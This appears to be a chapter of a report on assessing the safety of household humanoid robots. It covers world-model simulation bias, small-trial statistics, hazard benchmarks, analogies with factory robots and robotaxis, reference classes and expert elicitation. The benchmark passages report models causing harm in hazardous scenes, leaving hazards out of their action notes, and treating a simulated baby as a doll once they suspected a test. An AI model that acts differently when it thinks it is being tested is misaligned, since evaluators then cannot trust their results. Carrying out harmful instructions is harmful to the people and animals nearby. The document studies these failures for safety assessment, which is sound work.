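A world model is a neural network, trained on video, that predicts what a robot's cameras would see after each movement. The robot's own software responds to the predicted images, and a person or another AI model watches the resulting video and decides whether the task succeeded. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that the predicted scene must not only look realistic but also follow the robot's actions, and that the outcomes must agree with real ones.

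World models are already good at ranking robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that its ranking of eight robot models closely matched their real-world ranking, after only 100 hours of computing on one high-end chip. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), predicted success rates for six robot models, each tested on the same 90 starting situations, correlated at 0.983 with the real rates.

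Simulated rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones, since adding ten points to every simulated rate would leave the correlation unchanged. The errors also tend to make robots look better than they are. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that tasks were easier in both world models it tested than in reality, and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in simulation.

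*DreamTrue* (2026) traces part of this bias to failed grasps that a world model shows as successes. According to the line fitted to the older model's results, a robot that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. An improved model cut the average error, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1. A seven-point error may not matter much when choosing the better of two robots, but it is 70,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million risk.

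### What 50 successful trials can show

Most tests of robot foundation models on real hardware are small. For each trial, a researcher sets out some objects, gives an instruction, scores the attempt and puts everything back. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that practical constraints often limit such tests to between 10 and 60 trials, and that researchers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 56% to 94%.

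Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a way to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. They run some tests both in simulation and in reality, then use the average difference to correct the simulated score. Suppose a robot scores 80% in simulation over hundreds of objects. On 60 objects tested both ways, it scores 78% in simulation and 70% in reality. The corrected estimate is 80% minus the 8-point difference, or 72%. The method also gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the correction.

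In the main experiment, a robot arm picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 objects tested both on the real robot and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval was 14% narrower than with the real trials alone. Matching that without the simulator would have taken over 25% more real testing. In a second experiment, where simulated and real scores were less closely related, it would have taken over 20% more. In a third, the scores were unrelated and the simulator didn't help. Even when the scores are related, running more simulations eventually stops helping, because the correction for the simulator's errors still depends on 60 real results.

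The correction from paired trials is imprecise for rare harm. If the simulator and reality agreed on whether someone got hurt in all 60 paired trials, they could still disagree up to about 5% of the time, and millions of simulated runs without an injury wouldn't lower that limit.

Fifty successes in 50 real trials have the same weakness. A robot that seriously injures someone once in a million tasks has a 99.995% chance of passing such a test, and one that does so once in 1,000 tasks still has a 95% chance. The test therefore barely distinguishes the two robots, although one is a thousand times more likely to injure someone. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is below one in a million would take 3 million trials without a serious injury, or nearly six years at one trial a minute, day and night.

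### Do the models recognise physical danger?

Another kind of test presents a model with a dangerous situation and checks whether it notices the danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, ASIMOV-2.0, built from injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. AI models turned the reports into short written scenarios and videos, and people supplied the correct answers. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in their mouth, and the model has to identify the likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action.

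The best models of September 2025 identified the type of injury in 92% of written scenarios on average. On video, GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. When models had to apply a robot's physical limits to a picture, for example by pointing only to objects light enough for the robot to lift, they broke the stated limit in 39% to 75% of cases.

Recognising a danger is only useful if the model acts on it. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on household tasks in a simulator, with 388 risks across 161 scenarios. A model passed a task only if it finished it and took each precaution at the right time, such as wiping a dirty plate before putting an apple on it. GPT-4o finished 81% of the tasks but passed only 34%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, passing 42.5%. When Lu and colleagues told the models exactly which precautions to take,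 GPT-4o's pass rate doubled to 67.5%, so its main difficulty had been noticing the risks.

Those models are now old, but the gap remains in current ones. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve general-purpose models that controlled a simulated robot arm through simple commands. Each of 91 scenes paired an instruction with a hazard, such as "close the microwave" when a cat was in the way of the door. None of the tasks could be finished safely, so the correct response was to refuse. The researchers also asked each model, without letting it act, whether following the instruction would be risky. The last column below gives results for twelve similar tasks with no hazard.

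| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm | Completed safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93% | 3% | 3% | 8% |

GPT-6 Luna, a smaller, cheaper model that a robot maker might well choose, recognised the most dangers of the five and caused the most harm. In about half of all harmful cases, the models never mentioned the hazard or the victim in the notes they wrote while acting. A low harm rate is reassuring only if the robot can do its job. Qwen3-VL-235B did little harm because it could do very little. The same was true of vision-language-action models, which control the arm directly and almost never stayed still in response to a hazard. After extra training on harmless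 tasks, one version of π0.5 completed 39% of the safe tasks instead of 19%, and its harm rate rose from 19% to 35%.

The averages also depend on the choice of scenes. GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in scenes involving burns to people or animals, but it caused harm in 95% of the poisoning scenes, such as one with an instruction to put medicine within a baby's reach. Without the poisoning scenes, its overall harm rate would fall from 39% to 18%.

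For the same reason, none of these percentages is a rate of harm in real homes. A benchmark makes dangerous situations common, as importance sampling does, but nobody has the weights needed to convert the results into real-world rates. If one household task in 10,000 resembled these scenes, GPT-6 Astra's 39% would mean 39 harmful outcomes per million tasks. If only one in 10 million did, it would mean about one harmful outcome per 25 million tasks. Filming what people ask robots to do at home might reduce this uncertainty more than another benchmark would.

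Google DeepMind's latest model for directing robots shows how far developers rely on such scores. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call it the company's safest and say that it stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. But the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use it where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage, which, read literally, rules out much ordinary housework.

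### Hazards that the tests leave out

A simulator can contain only hazards that someone thought of and could build. Chang and colleagues started with 57 types of household hazard from safety standards and insurance surveys and kept 17. They dropped gas leaks, chemical burns and burning clothes, among others, because objects in their simulator have no temperature or contents. Lu and colleagues excluded very rare risks and those that were hard to simulate. Nobody in their simulated homes moves except the robot. Very rare risks and unpredictable people are much of what an assessor needs to know about.

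Hospital records can help identify hazards that designers might not imagine, because they describe real injuries. But most of those accidents didn't involve robots, and a robot may fail in ways no person would. Companies can look for those failures in their own logs and check whether their simulator could have reproduced them. If it could have reproduced only 60 of the last 100 near misses in real use, its injury estimate is missing a large part of the problem, and the company can use the other 40 to decide what to add. This check doesn't reveal hazards that have yet to cause a near miss.

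Benchmarks are also simpler than real homes. Chang and colleagues used one table, a fixed starting position for each scene and short commands. Their simulator registers that a box of tissues is on a lit burner, but not whether the kitchen catches fire. These simplifications matter less when a model fails than when it passes. If a model closes a microwave door on a clearly visible cat, its developer should fix that fault, however artificial the kitchen. But a model that passes may still fail in dim light with three children talking. Trials on real hardware can come closer to the conditions in a home, but they allow far fewer runs.

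Most of these tests also leave out people who try to make robots misbehave. Chang and colleagues included a mild version by rewording instructions to disguise the hazard or give an innocent reason for the task. Average harm rates for the reworded instructions were between 35% and 41%, close to the 37.5% for the plain wording, although some weaker models refused much less often when the wording was vague. These averages mainly show that an ordinary instruction in a dangerous scene is already enough to cause harm. They are weak evidence of how well a robot would withstand a determined attacker.

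### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A capable model may recognise that a simulated kitchen is fake, which could bias the results. It might take less care because no real baby is present, or more care because it has learned that testers reward caution. Chang and colleagues saw signs of less care, as models often called the baby a doll and carried on, so the researchers told the models that the home and everything in it was real.

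This reduced harm only slightly on average, from about 40% to 37%. A longer reminder that the people and animals were living beings, not dolls or toys, reduced it to 30%. But that wording also draws attention to possible victims, so it may have worked as a safety warning rather than by making the scene more believable. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and a model may not believe what it is told. Tests on real hardware don't fully avoid the problem, because testers would have to use dolls in place of babies, and a good vision model could notice that.

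Developers can still measure how much a model's behaviour depends on such cues by running the same scene with and without signs that it is a test. Any difference is a reason to trust the test result less. They can also compare tests with normal use. If a robot stops for 98% of people who cross its path in the simulator but only 90% in a real warehouse, the simulator overstates how reliably the robot stops. The model may recognise the simulator, or the simulated people may be easier to see.

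## When is another technology a sound guide?

A company about to sell its first humanoids for housework has no injury record, and it can't learn from tests how often dangerous situations will arise in real homes. It can look instead at machines that people have used for longer. Factory robots, robotaxis, autopilots and lawnmowers all resemble a household humanoid in some way, but they suggest very different levels of risk.

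### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts with two things that are alike in some respects. One of them, the source, has a further feature, and we infer that the other, the target, may have it too. For example, factory arms and humanoids both have strong motors. Factory arms have crushed people against fixed objects, so a humanoid might crush someone against a kitchen counter. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, 2013).

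Counting similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument. The encyclopedia gives the example of arguing that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but ancient Mars was probably the better place for life, because cold hinders life. Similarly, giving a humanoid the strength of a factory arm would make the two machines more alike without making the humanoid as safe.

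The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a sound analogy in 1966. The similarities must include observable ones, they must have a causal connection to the predicted feature, and the target must not lack anything essential to the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers these conditions useful but too strict. For example, in 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, but the experiment was well worth doing. What counts as essential also depends on the conclusion. The fence around a factory arm greatly affects how often the arm hits people, but not how soon its motors wear out.

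Paul Bartha's later account has two conditions. The known similarities must be clearly connected to the predicted feature in the source, and there must be reason to think that connection could hold in the target. Suppose a company argues that its humanoid will rarely hurt bystanders because it has the same motors as a factory arm that rarely does. This argument fails the first condition because the arm's good record comes from its fence, not its motors. If the company cites the fence instead, the argument fails the second condition because a home has no fence. The argument about the kitchen counter meets both conditions. In factories, strong arms crush people against hard surfaces, and a kitchen with a humanoid in it has both.

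Nobody has found a general rule that separates good analogies from bad ones. An assessor has to explain why the other technology was safe or dangerous, and then check whether the same causes are present in the new setting.

### Borrowing a number, a hazard or a remedy

How similar another technology must be to the physical AI system depends on what the assessor wants to use it for. Estimating an injury rate requires the closest match, because the rate depends on everything that makes injuries more or less likely, including how people behave, and on which injuries they report. One shared mechanism is enough to suggest a hazard, but only as something to investigate.

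Medicine has an example of the more modest kind of argument. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's other effects, and tests on animals and then people showed that it was a good painkiller. The effect on the mice's tails was a reason to run those tests, but he couldn't have used it to work out what dose a patient would need.

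Factory accidents can suggest tests for humanoids in the same way. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes an American operator who crossed a safety rail in 1984 to clear up scrap metal, three weeks after taking a one-week robotics course. The back end of the robot, which he had apparently thought was safe, crushed him. A humanoid's maker should therefore check whether its elbows or back could hit someone when it turns round in a narrow kitchen. This test is useful even if humanoids and factory robots kill people at different rates.

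A remedy carries over only if the conditions that made it work do too. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it. He accidentally started the robot, which crushed him. According to Posch, his colleagues didn't know that opening the fence would turn it off. An obvious stop button that any visitor could understand seems worth copying in homes, but cutting the power has a different effect on a machine with two legs, which may fall over. If a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases

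60 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules

or about 16 times the energy of the same robot walking at one metre per second. The stop button would have to make the robot sit or kneel first, which requires its software to be working.

### Four machines compared with a humanoid at home

The table describes typical machines of each kind. There are exceptions, such as factory robots that work without fences.

| | Factory robots | Robotaxis | Aircraft automation | Household machines | Humanoid in a home |
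|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | High | Very high | Extreme | Mostly low | Moderate, plus what it carries |
| Contact with people | Fences prevent it | Always a failure | Rarely relevant | Frequent | Frequent, sometimes necessary |
| Variety of tasks | Very few | One | Few | One each | Open-ended |
| Trained supervision | Workers on site | Remote staff | Pilots | None | Little or none |
| Software changes | Rare | Frequent | Rare, after approval | Few | Frequent |
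| Failures shared across a fleet | Limited | Likely | Possible | Mostly hardware defects | Likely |

Caged factory robots can show which hazards to expect from home robots, but they are a poor guide to how often accidents will happen. In Layne's study of American robot deaths, most happened during maintenance, and someone who reaches in to free a stuck robot at home faces a similar hazard. In 1979 Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford factory in Michigan to fetch parts by hand because the automated system had a fault, and a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him. The main remedy used in factories is harder to apply in homes. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for manufacturers and another for complete systems and how companies put them together. In a home, a family would have to do that second job when deciding where the robot should work.

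Better software doesn't necessarily reduce injuries. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Some of this increase could come from people having to work faster to keep up with the robots, which would make it weaker evidence of risk from robots in homes.

Robotaxis are closest to humanoids in their software. They rely on learned models, receive frequent updates and carry untrained members of the public, and one flaw can affect a whole fleet. But their safety methods centre on avoiding contact, and Alt and colleagues point out that most physical tasks require it. The developer of a robot that helps people out of chairs needs to know whether the robot used the right force in the right place, which a count of contacts doesn't show.

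This is a strong argument against applying the robotaxi injury rate to humanoids, but robotaxis are still relevant. A humanoid walking down a hallway also has to notice people and avoid them. The comparison would be closer if a company restricted its first robots to handling objects and didn't let them touch people. The difference in energy is another reason not to apply the rate. A 2.3-tonne car at 25 miles per hour has about 144,000 joules of kinetic energy, some 300 times as much as the falling humanoid. A household robot can also do serious harm with very little energy of its own, for example by spilling hot oil.

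Aircraft automation is most useful as a warning about shared failures. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, software new to that model pushed the nose down after one sensor gave a false reading. This happened even though aviation has professional pilots and regulators who approve software before it flies, and homes have neither. Grounding every aircraft of the type, as was done after the crashes, would also be harder to do with robots. Alt and colleagues note that shutting down a robot fleet may mean sending people to many homes and hospitals, and that keeping every robot permanently online so that its maker can intervene creates security and privacy risks. A shutdown would also leave anyone who depends on a robot to get out of bed worse off.

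Household machines such as mowers, cookers and power tools match the setting best. Their users have no training, ignore manuals and have children and pets. Hospitals record many of the resulting injuries, though usually not the hours of use. But most of these machines do one thing, and only when somebody starts them. A cooker can burn a child who touches it, but it can't carry a hot pan to where the child is sitting. Robot vacuum cleaners move about on their own, but they are too light and slow to be much of a guide to the risks of a machine the size of an adult.

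None of the four technologies is a good match overall, so it makes more sense to choose a guide for each hazard than one for the whole robot. Factory robots are the best guide to crushing, household machines to burns and misuse, and robotaxis and aircraft to bad updates.

### How analogies for AI mislead

People also compare AI with other things in public debate, often without checking whether the comparison fits. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, from brains and animals to electricity and nuclear weapons. He warns that choosing one analogy hides the others, and that an analogy can miss an important trait of the technology or suggest one it doesn't have. It can also keep people from understanding the technology on its own terms.

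In one of Maas's examples, some people compared releasing AI systems that criminals could misuse to publishing software flaws, which has traditionally helped defenders fix them. Maas points out that the comparison may fail because the weaknesses that AI can be used to exploit are often in society, where repairs can take much longer. A robot maker could make a similar mistake by treating its product like a phone. It can update a robot's software overnight, but if the robot's hand has no force sensor, fixing that requires a new part.

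A humanoid's shape suggests an analogy with people. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025) mentions work by Inie, Zukerman and Bender that identifies eight ways in which people describe AI as if it were human. This habit could be dangerous with robots. A person who can carry a full glass of milk across a room will also know not to put it on a tilted table, but Perlo and colleagues use this case to show what a humanoid might get wrong. Someone who has watched the robot carry the glass perfectly may not think to check where it will put the glass down.

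It is less clear how much such comparisons influence people. The Institute for Law & AI report describes a 2011 experiment in which people read a text that called crime either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement, but most of the "virus" group recommended it too.

According to Maas, analogies help people with little time or technical knowledge to think about a new technology, and avoiding them may be impossible, since even apparently neutral definitions emphasise some features over others. He suggests asking what other comparisons were available, which features each one hides, and what would follow from choosing it. Analogies are also useful for assessing a new kind of robot, because an assessor with no accident record needs another source for a prior, and several imperfect comparisons can supply one.

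### From one comparison to a reference class

An assessor who has many similar past cases can use statistics instead of a single comparison. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes reference class forecasting in three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past cases, finds how their results varied, and estimates where the new case probably falls in that range. This usually moves the first guess toward the class average and widens the margin of error.

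A story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman shows why this can help. He was on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar projects had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He thought his own team was slightly below average. The team finished after eight years. The expert had known about the earlier projects but hadn't used them in his first estimate.

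Robot makers may be prone to the same optimism, and they also have a commercial reason to give low estimates. But Flyvbjerg acknowledges that reference class forecasting can miss outcomes with no precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. He argues that most projects are new only to their planners and use technology that others know well. That argument doesn't apply to a humanoid doing housework, which is new to everyone.

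*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that choosing which class of cases to compare against takes "both art and science". Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. A humanoid robot in the flat of an 80-year-old who lives alone belongs to the class of powered machines in homes, the class of machines used by people over 75, and the class of products in their first year on sale. Each class may have a different injury rate, and nothing about the robot makes one of them the correct class. Narrower classes match it better but contain fewer cases. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem also arises for people who don't define probability as a frequency, because anyone who wants probabilities to guide what they believe has to decide which facts about a case to take into account.

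Statistics can help with part of the choice. A University of Kent blog post discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng to compare classes using Akaike's information criterion, a formula that favours simple models that fit past data well. With enough records, this method could show whether dividing mower accidents by the user's age improves predictions, but not whether mowers or robotaxis are the better guide to humanoids, because there are no humanoid results to compare with the predictions.

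Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that choosing a reference class becomes easier for someone making many predictions at once, though statistics alone still can't settle a single case. A company with robots in 100,000 homes could check its forecasts for flats, for older owners and for homes with children, and correct them where they were wrong. It couldn't do much of this with robots in only 50 homes.

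### The dispute over the "outside view"

Kahneman and others call a forecast based on a reference class the "outside view", and one based on the details of the case the "inside view". Some evidence for the outside view comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that won a forecasting tournament about world events. The project asked its trained forecasters to record which techniques they used. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that using reference classes was correlated with greater accuracy, though better forecasters may simply have used the technique more.

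Supporters of using comparisons think they work even for events that seem to have no precedent. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* argues that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and that good forecasters looked for comparison classes even for the stand-off between a new Greek government and its creditors. But governments had defaulted or negotiated with creditors many times before, while a general-purpose robot in a home has far fewer precedents.

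Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) objected that people who forecast AI were using the term for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and dismissing claims that sounded strange. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and thought the rest gained credibility from research on a different method. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead.

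After a comment from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo added that people also use the term "reference class forecasting" for loose analogies, when it should require more cases and a closer match. Yudkowsky's test was whether the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other. A humanoid differs from any robot vacuum far more than two robot vacuums differ from each other, so a forecast for humanoids based on the record of robot vacuums would be an analogy, even with millions of vacuums in use.

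Some readers thought Kokotajlo's advice went too far. Alex Altair replied that the distinction between inside and outside views was real and useful, and that people could ask what a speaker meant. Another reader suggested that outside views rely on patterns and inside views on mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by his advice.

His advice seems right for a written safety assessment, because naming the method takes only one sentence. The claim "On the outside view, household robots will be safe" could rest on a count of injuries or on a feeling that alarming predictions are usually wrong. The distinction between patterns and mechanisms is still useful, but the two aren't alternatives, because under Bartha's conditions an assessor needs some idea of the mechanism to know whether a pattern will carry over.

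### An estimate from two reference classes

Suppose a company plans to put 10,000 humanoid robots in homes, each working 1,000 hours a year, and wants to estimate how many serious injuries to expect. Suppose also, using invented rates, that factory robots cause 0.2 serious injuries per million hours and household machines cause 5. Over the humanoids' 10 million hours a year, the factory robot rate gives 2 serious injuries and the household machine rate gives 50, so the choice of comparison changes the estimate by a factor of 25.

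The company's assessor thinks household machines are the better guide, since homes have no fences and no trained staff, and gives them a weight of 70%. If the weights are the probabilities that each class has the right rate, the expected number is

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 50 ≈ 36 injuries a year

If the assessor thinks instead that the true rate lies between the two, a weighted geometric mean, 2^0.3 × 50^0.7 or about 19, may be a better central estimate. The first figure is the right one for planning compensation or deciding whether to go ahead, because it gives full weight to the chance of the worse outcome.

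Both figures assume that humanoids can't be more dangerous than the more dangerous of the two classes. But neither class includes machines that carry boiling water around a home, or that could receive the same bad update in 10,000 kitchens overnight. If the assessor assigns a 10% probability to a rate of 25 injuries per million hours, or 250 a year, and reduces the other probabilities in proportion, to 27% and 63%, the expected number rises to 57 injuries a year. Nearly half of that number comes from the possibility with the least evidence behind it.

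A trial can change these weights. If 100 robots work 100,000 hours in total, the expected number of serious injuries is 0.02, 0.5 or 2.5, depending on which of the three rates is correct. The assessor can use the Poisson distribution to calculate how probable the observed number of injuries is under each rate, then update the weights as the hospital safety officer did for the meal robot.

| | Factory robots | Household machines | Worse than both | Expected injuries a year |
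|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 27% | 63% | 10% | 57 |
| No serious injury | 40% | 58% | 1% | 33 |
| One serious injury | 2% | 88% | 9% | 68 |

A trial with no serious injuries almost rules out the worst possibility but does little to distinguish between the other two. A single serious injury nearly rules out the factory class, because the chance of seeing one at that class's rate is only about 2%. These conclusions depend on the trial homes being typical. If the company had chosen careful owners without children, a trial with no serious injuries should shift the weights less.

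The company can also learn which class fits better without waiting for an injury, by recording who is nearby while the robot works. If the robot did 80% of its work in an empty home, those hours would be more like work behind a factory fence. Applying the factory rate to those 8 million hours and the household rate to the other 2 million gives about 12 serious injuries a year, compared with 50 if the household rate applied to all of them. The lower estimate would be too low if the robot often left hazards that could hurt people after they came home, such as a hob left on or a toy at the top of the stairs. The company should therefore also inspect the rooms after the robot leaves them.

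## How can expert judgement be collected and checked?

The company's assessor alone chose the 70% weight for household machines. Asking 20 specialists might produce a better figure, but only if the company can tell well-founded answers from confident guesses. Past forecasts of self-driving cars show that this is hard to do.

### The record of self-driving forecasts

In 2016 the US transport secretary, Anthony Foxx, said that fully autonomous cars would be everywhere by 2021 (*Where's My Self-Driving Car?*, 2021). General Motors predicted that it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019, and Ford predicted that it would do so by 2021 (AEI, *Your autonomous vehicle ride might take a while*). In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. The roboticist Brooks counted none at the end of 2020 (*Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January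 01*, 2021).

Brooks also keeps a list of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, mostly by executives, which he took from a web page in 2017. By January 2021, 12 of the 21 dates had passed without the forecast coming true. According to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), 18 of the 20 dates then on the list had passed by January 2026, and none of those forecasts had come true even late. A single shared mistake about how hard driving is could explain most of these failures, so they aren't 18 independent ones.

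Brooks, a sceptic, predicted in 2018 that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He acknowledges that Waymo's San Francisco service looked like one eight years early, but he doesn't count it because remote staff help the cars out of difficult situations. Whether his prediction was wrong depends on whether a car that gets remote help counts as driverless.

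When many people make forecasts, some will be right by chance. *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026) recalls a 2013 event in London where its author was asked when robotaxis would arrive in the city and jokingly answered 22 June 2026. As that date approached, three companies were waiting for regulators to let them start. The author says real estimates lay behind the joke, but one accurate forecast among so many is weak evidence of skill.

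These forecasts were about when the cars would arrive, not how safe they would be, but safety forecasts can fail for the same reasons. A date given without a probability could mean the speaker was 55% sure or 95% sure. Executives can also gain from optimism, and Brooks thinks Musk's forecast helped Tesla's share price. Credentials don't show whom to believe either. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts often disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, so they couldn't all have been right.

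### Three ways to run a panel

Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to obtain probabilities from experts and combine them. The experts all answer the same precisely worded question, such as how many serious injuries a company's 10,000 home robots will cause in their first year. Each expert gives a best estimate and a range.

In a Delphi study, each expert sends a private estimate, with reasons, to a coordinator, so the experts don't need to meet. The coordinator returns a summary of all the answers without names, the experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the core rules (repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction) to work from 1963. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a well-known expert. But answers can also converge because people drift toward the majority, so agreement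 in the last round doesn't show that the group is right.

In the Sheffield framework, experts meet with a facilitator. They read the same evidence, and each privately writes down a range and a best estimate. They then see all the answers and discuss the differences. Finally, the group agrees on one probability distribution by asking what an impartial observer who had heard the discussion would believe. Discussion can bring out knowledge that a questionnaire would miss, such as a nurse's observation that frightened patients grab whatever is holding them. But it also gives persuasive speakers more influence.

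The IDEA protocol combines parts of both. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, gives the steps:

1. The organiser recruits a diverse group.
2. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private first estimate.
3. The organiser combines the estimates and shows the experts the results.
4. The experts discuss the results with a facilitator.
5. Each expert gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organiser combines these.

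The IDEA protocol collects expert judgements without requiring the experts to agree. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asking 76 participants in eight groups to make estimates about 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Once the outcomes were known, the groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individual members.

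### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model adds a test of the experts. Before the real question, each expert answers seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the expert doesn't know. For each seed question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the range of answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest.

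Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. With N seed questions, let s be the share of true answers that fell in a bin and p the share that should have. The analyst calculates

T = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four bins

T is zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

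The information score rewards narrow ranges. The analyst takes a background range just wide enough to include every expert's values and the true answer, and adds 10% at each end. The score measures how much more concentrated an expert's probabilities are than an even spread over that range. For example, if the expert's 90% range covers the middle fifth of the background range, with the best estimate at its centre, the score is

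2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.1) + 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.4) ≈ 1.15

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score on the seed questions. The analyst can also exclude experts below a minimum calibration score, which the model sets at the level that gives the combined forecast the highest score.

Suppose an inspector, an engineer and a nurse each answer ten seed questions. Their 90% ranges cover 20%, 10% and 60% of the background range.

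| Expert | True answers in each bin, lowest to highest | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 88% |
| Engineer | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.3% |
| Nurse | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 12% |

The engineer gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them. The nurse's ranges always contained the true answer but were too wide to be very useful. The company then asks how likely its robots are to cause more than ten serious injuries in the first year. The inspector answers 5%, the engineer 60% and the nurse 20%. The plain average of these answers is 28%, while the average using Cooke's weights is 7%.

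That 7% depends heavily on a few of the engineer's answers. If two of the engineer's six misses had fallen in the middle bins, the engineer's weight would be 14% and the combined estimate would double, also to 14%. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a warning that ten seed questions aren't enough to show whether an expert is calibrated. According to the same source, it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 between calibrations.

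The scoring also assumes that seed questions are independent. If five of them are about robot sales in five countries, one unexpected trade dispute could make a good expert wrong on all five. In Calleo's simulations of related questions, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. Calleo estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

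### Do the weights beat a plain average?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and Louis Goossens in which Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But the comparison gave Cooke's weights an advantage, because it measured success with the method's own formula and tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them.

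A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the result on the rest. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 studies, holding back a fifth of the questions each time. Performance weights did better than plain averages in 26 of the 33, which would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good. The weighted forecasts were less well calibrated, but they scored higher because they were much more informative. A narrower range that misses the true value more often may be the worse choice for a decision about safety.

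A company could reasonably calculate both figures. If they lead to the same decision, the choice of weights doesn't matter. If they are as far apart as 7% and 28%, the company should find out why the experts disagree before relying on either.

### What panels have forecast about AI

The largest current panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in November 2025 with 339 experts. It also includes members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

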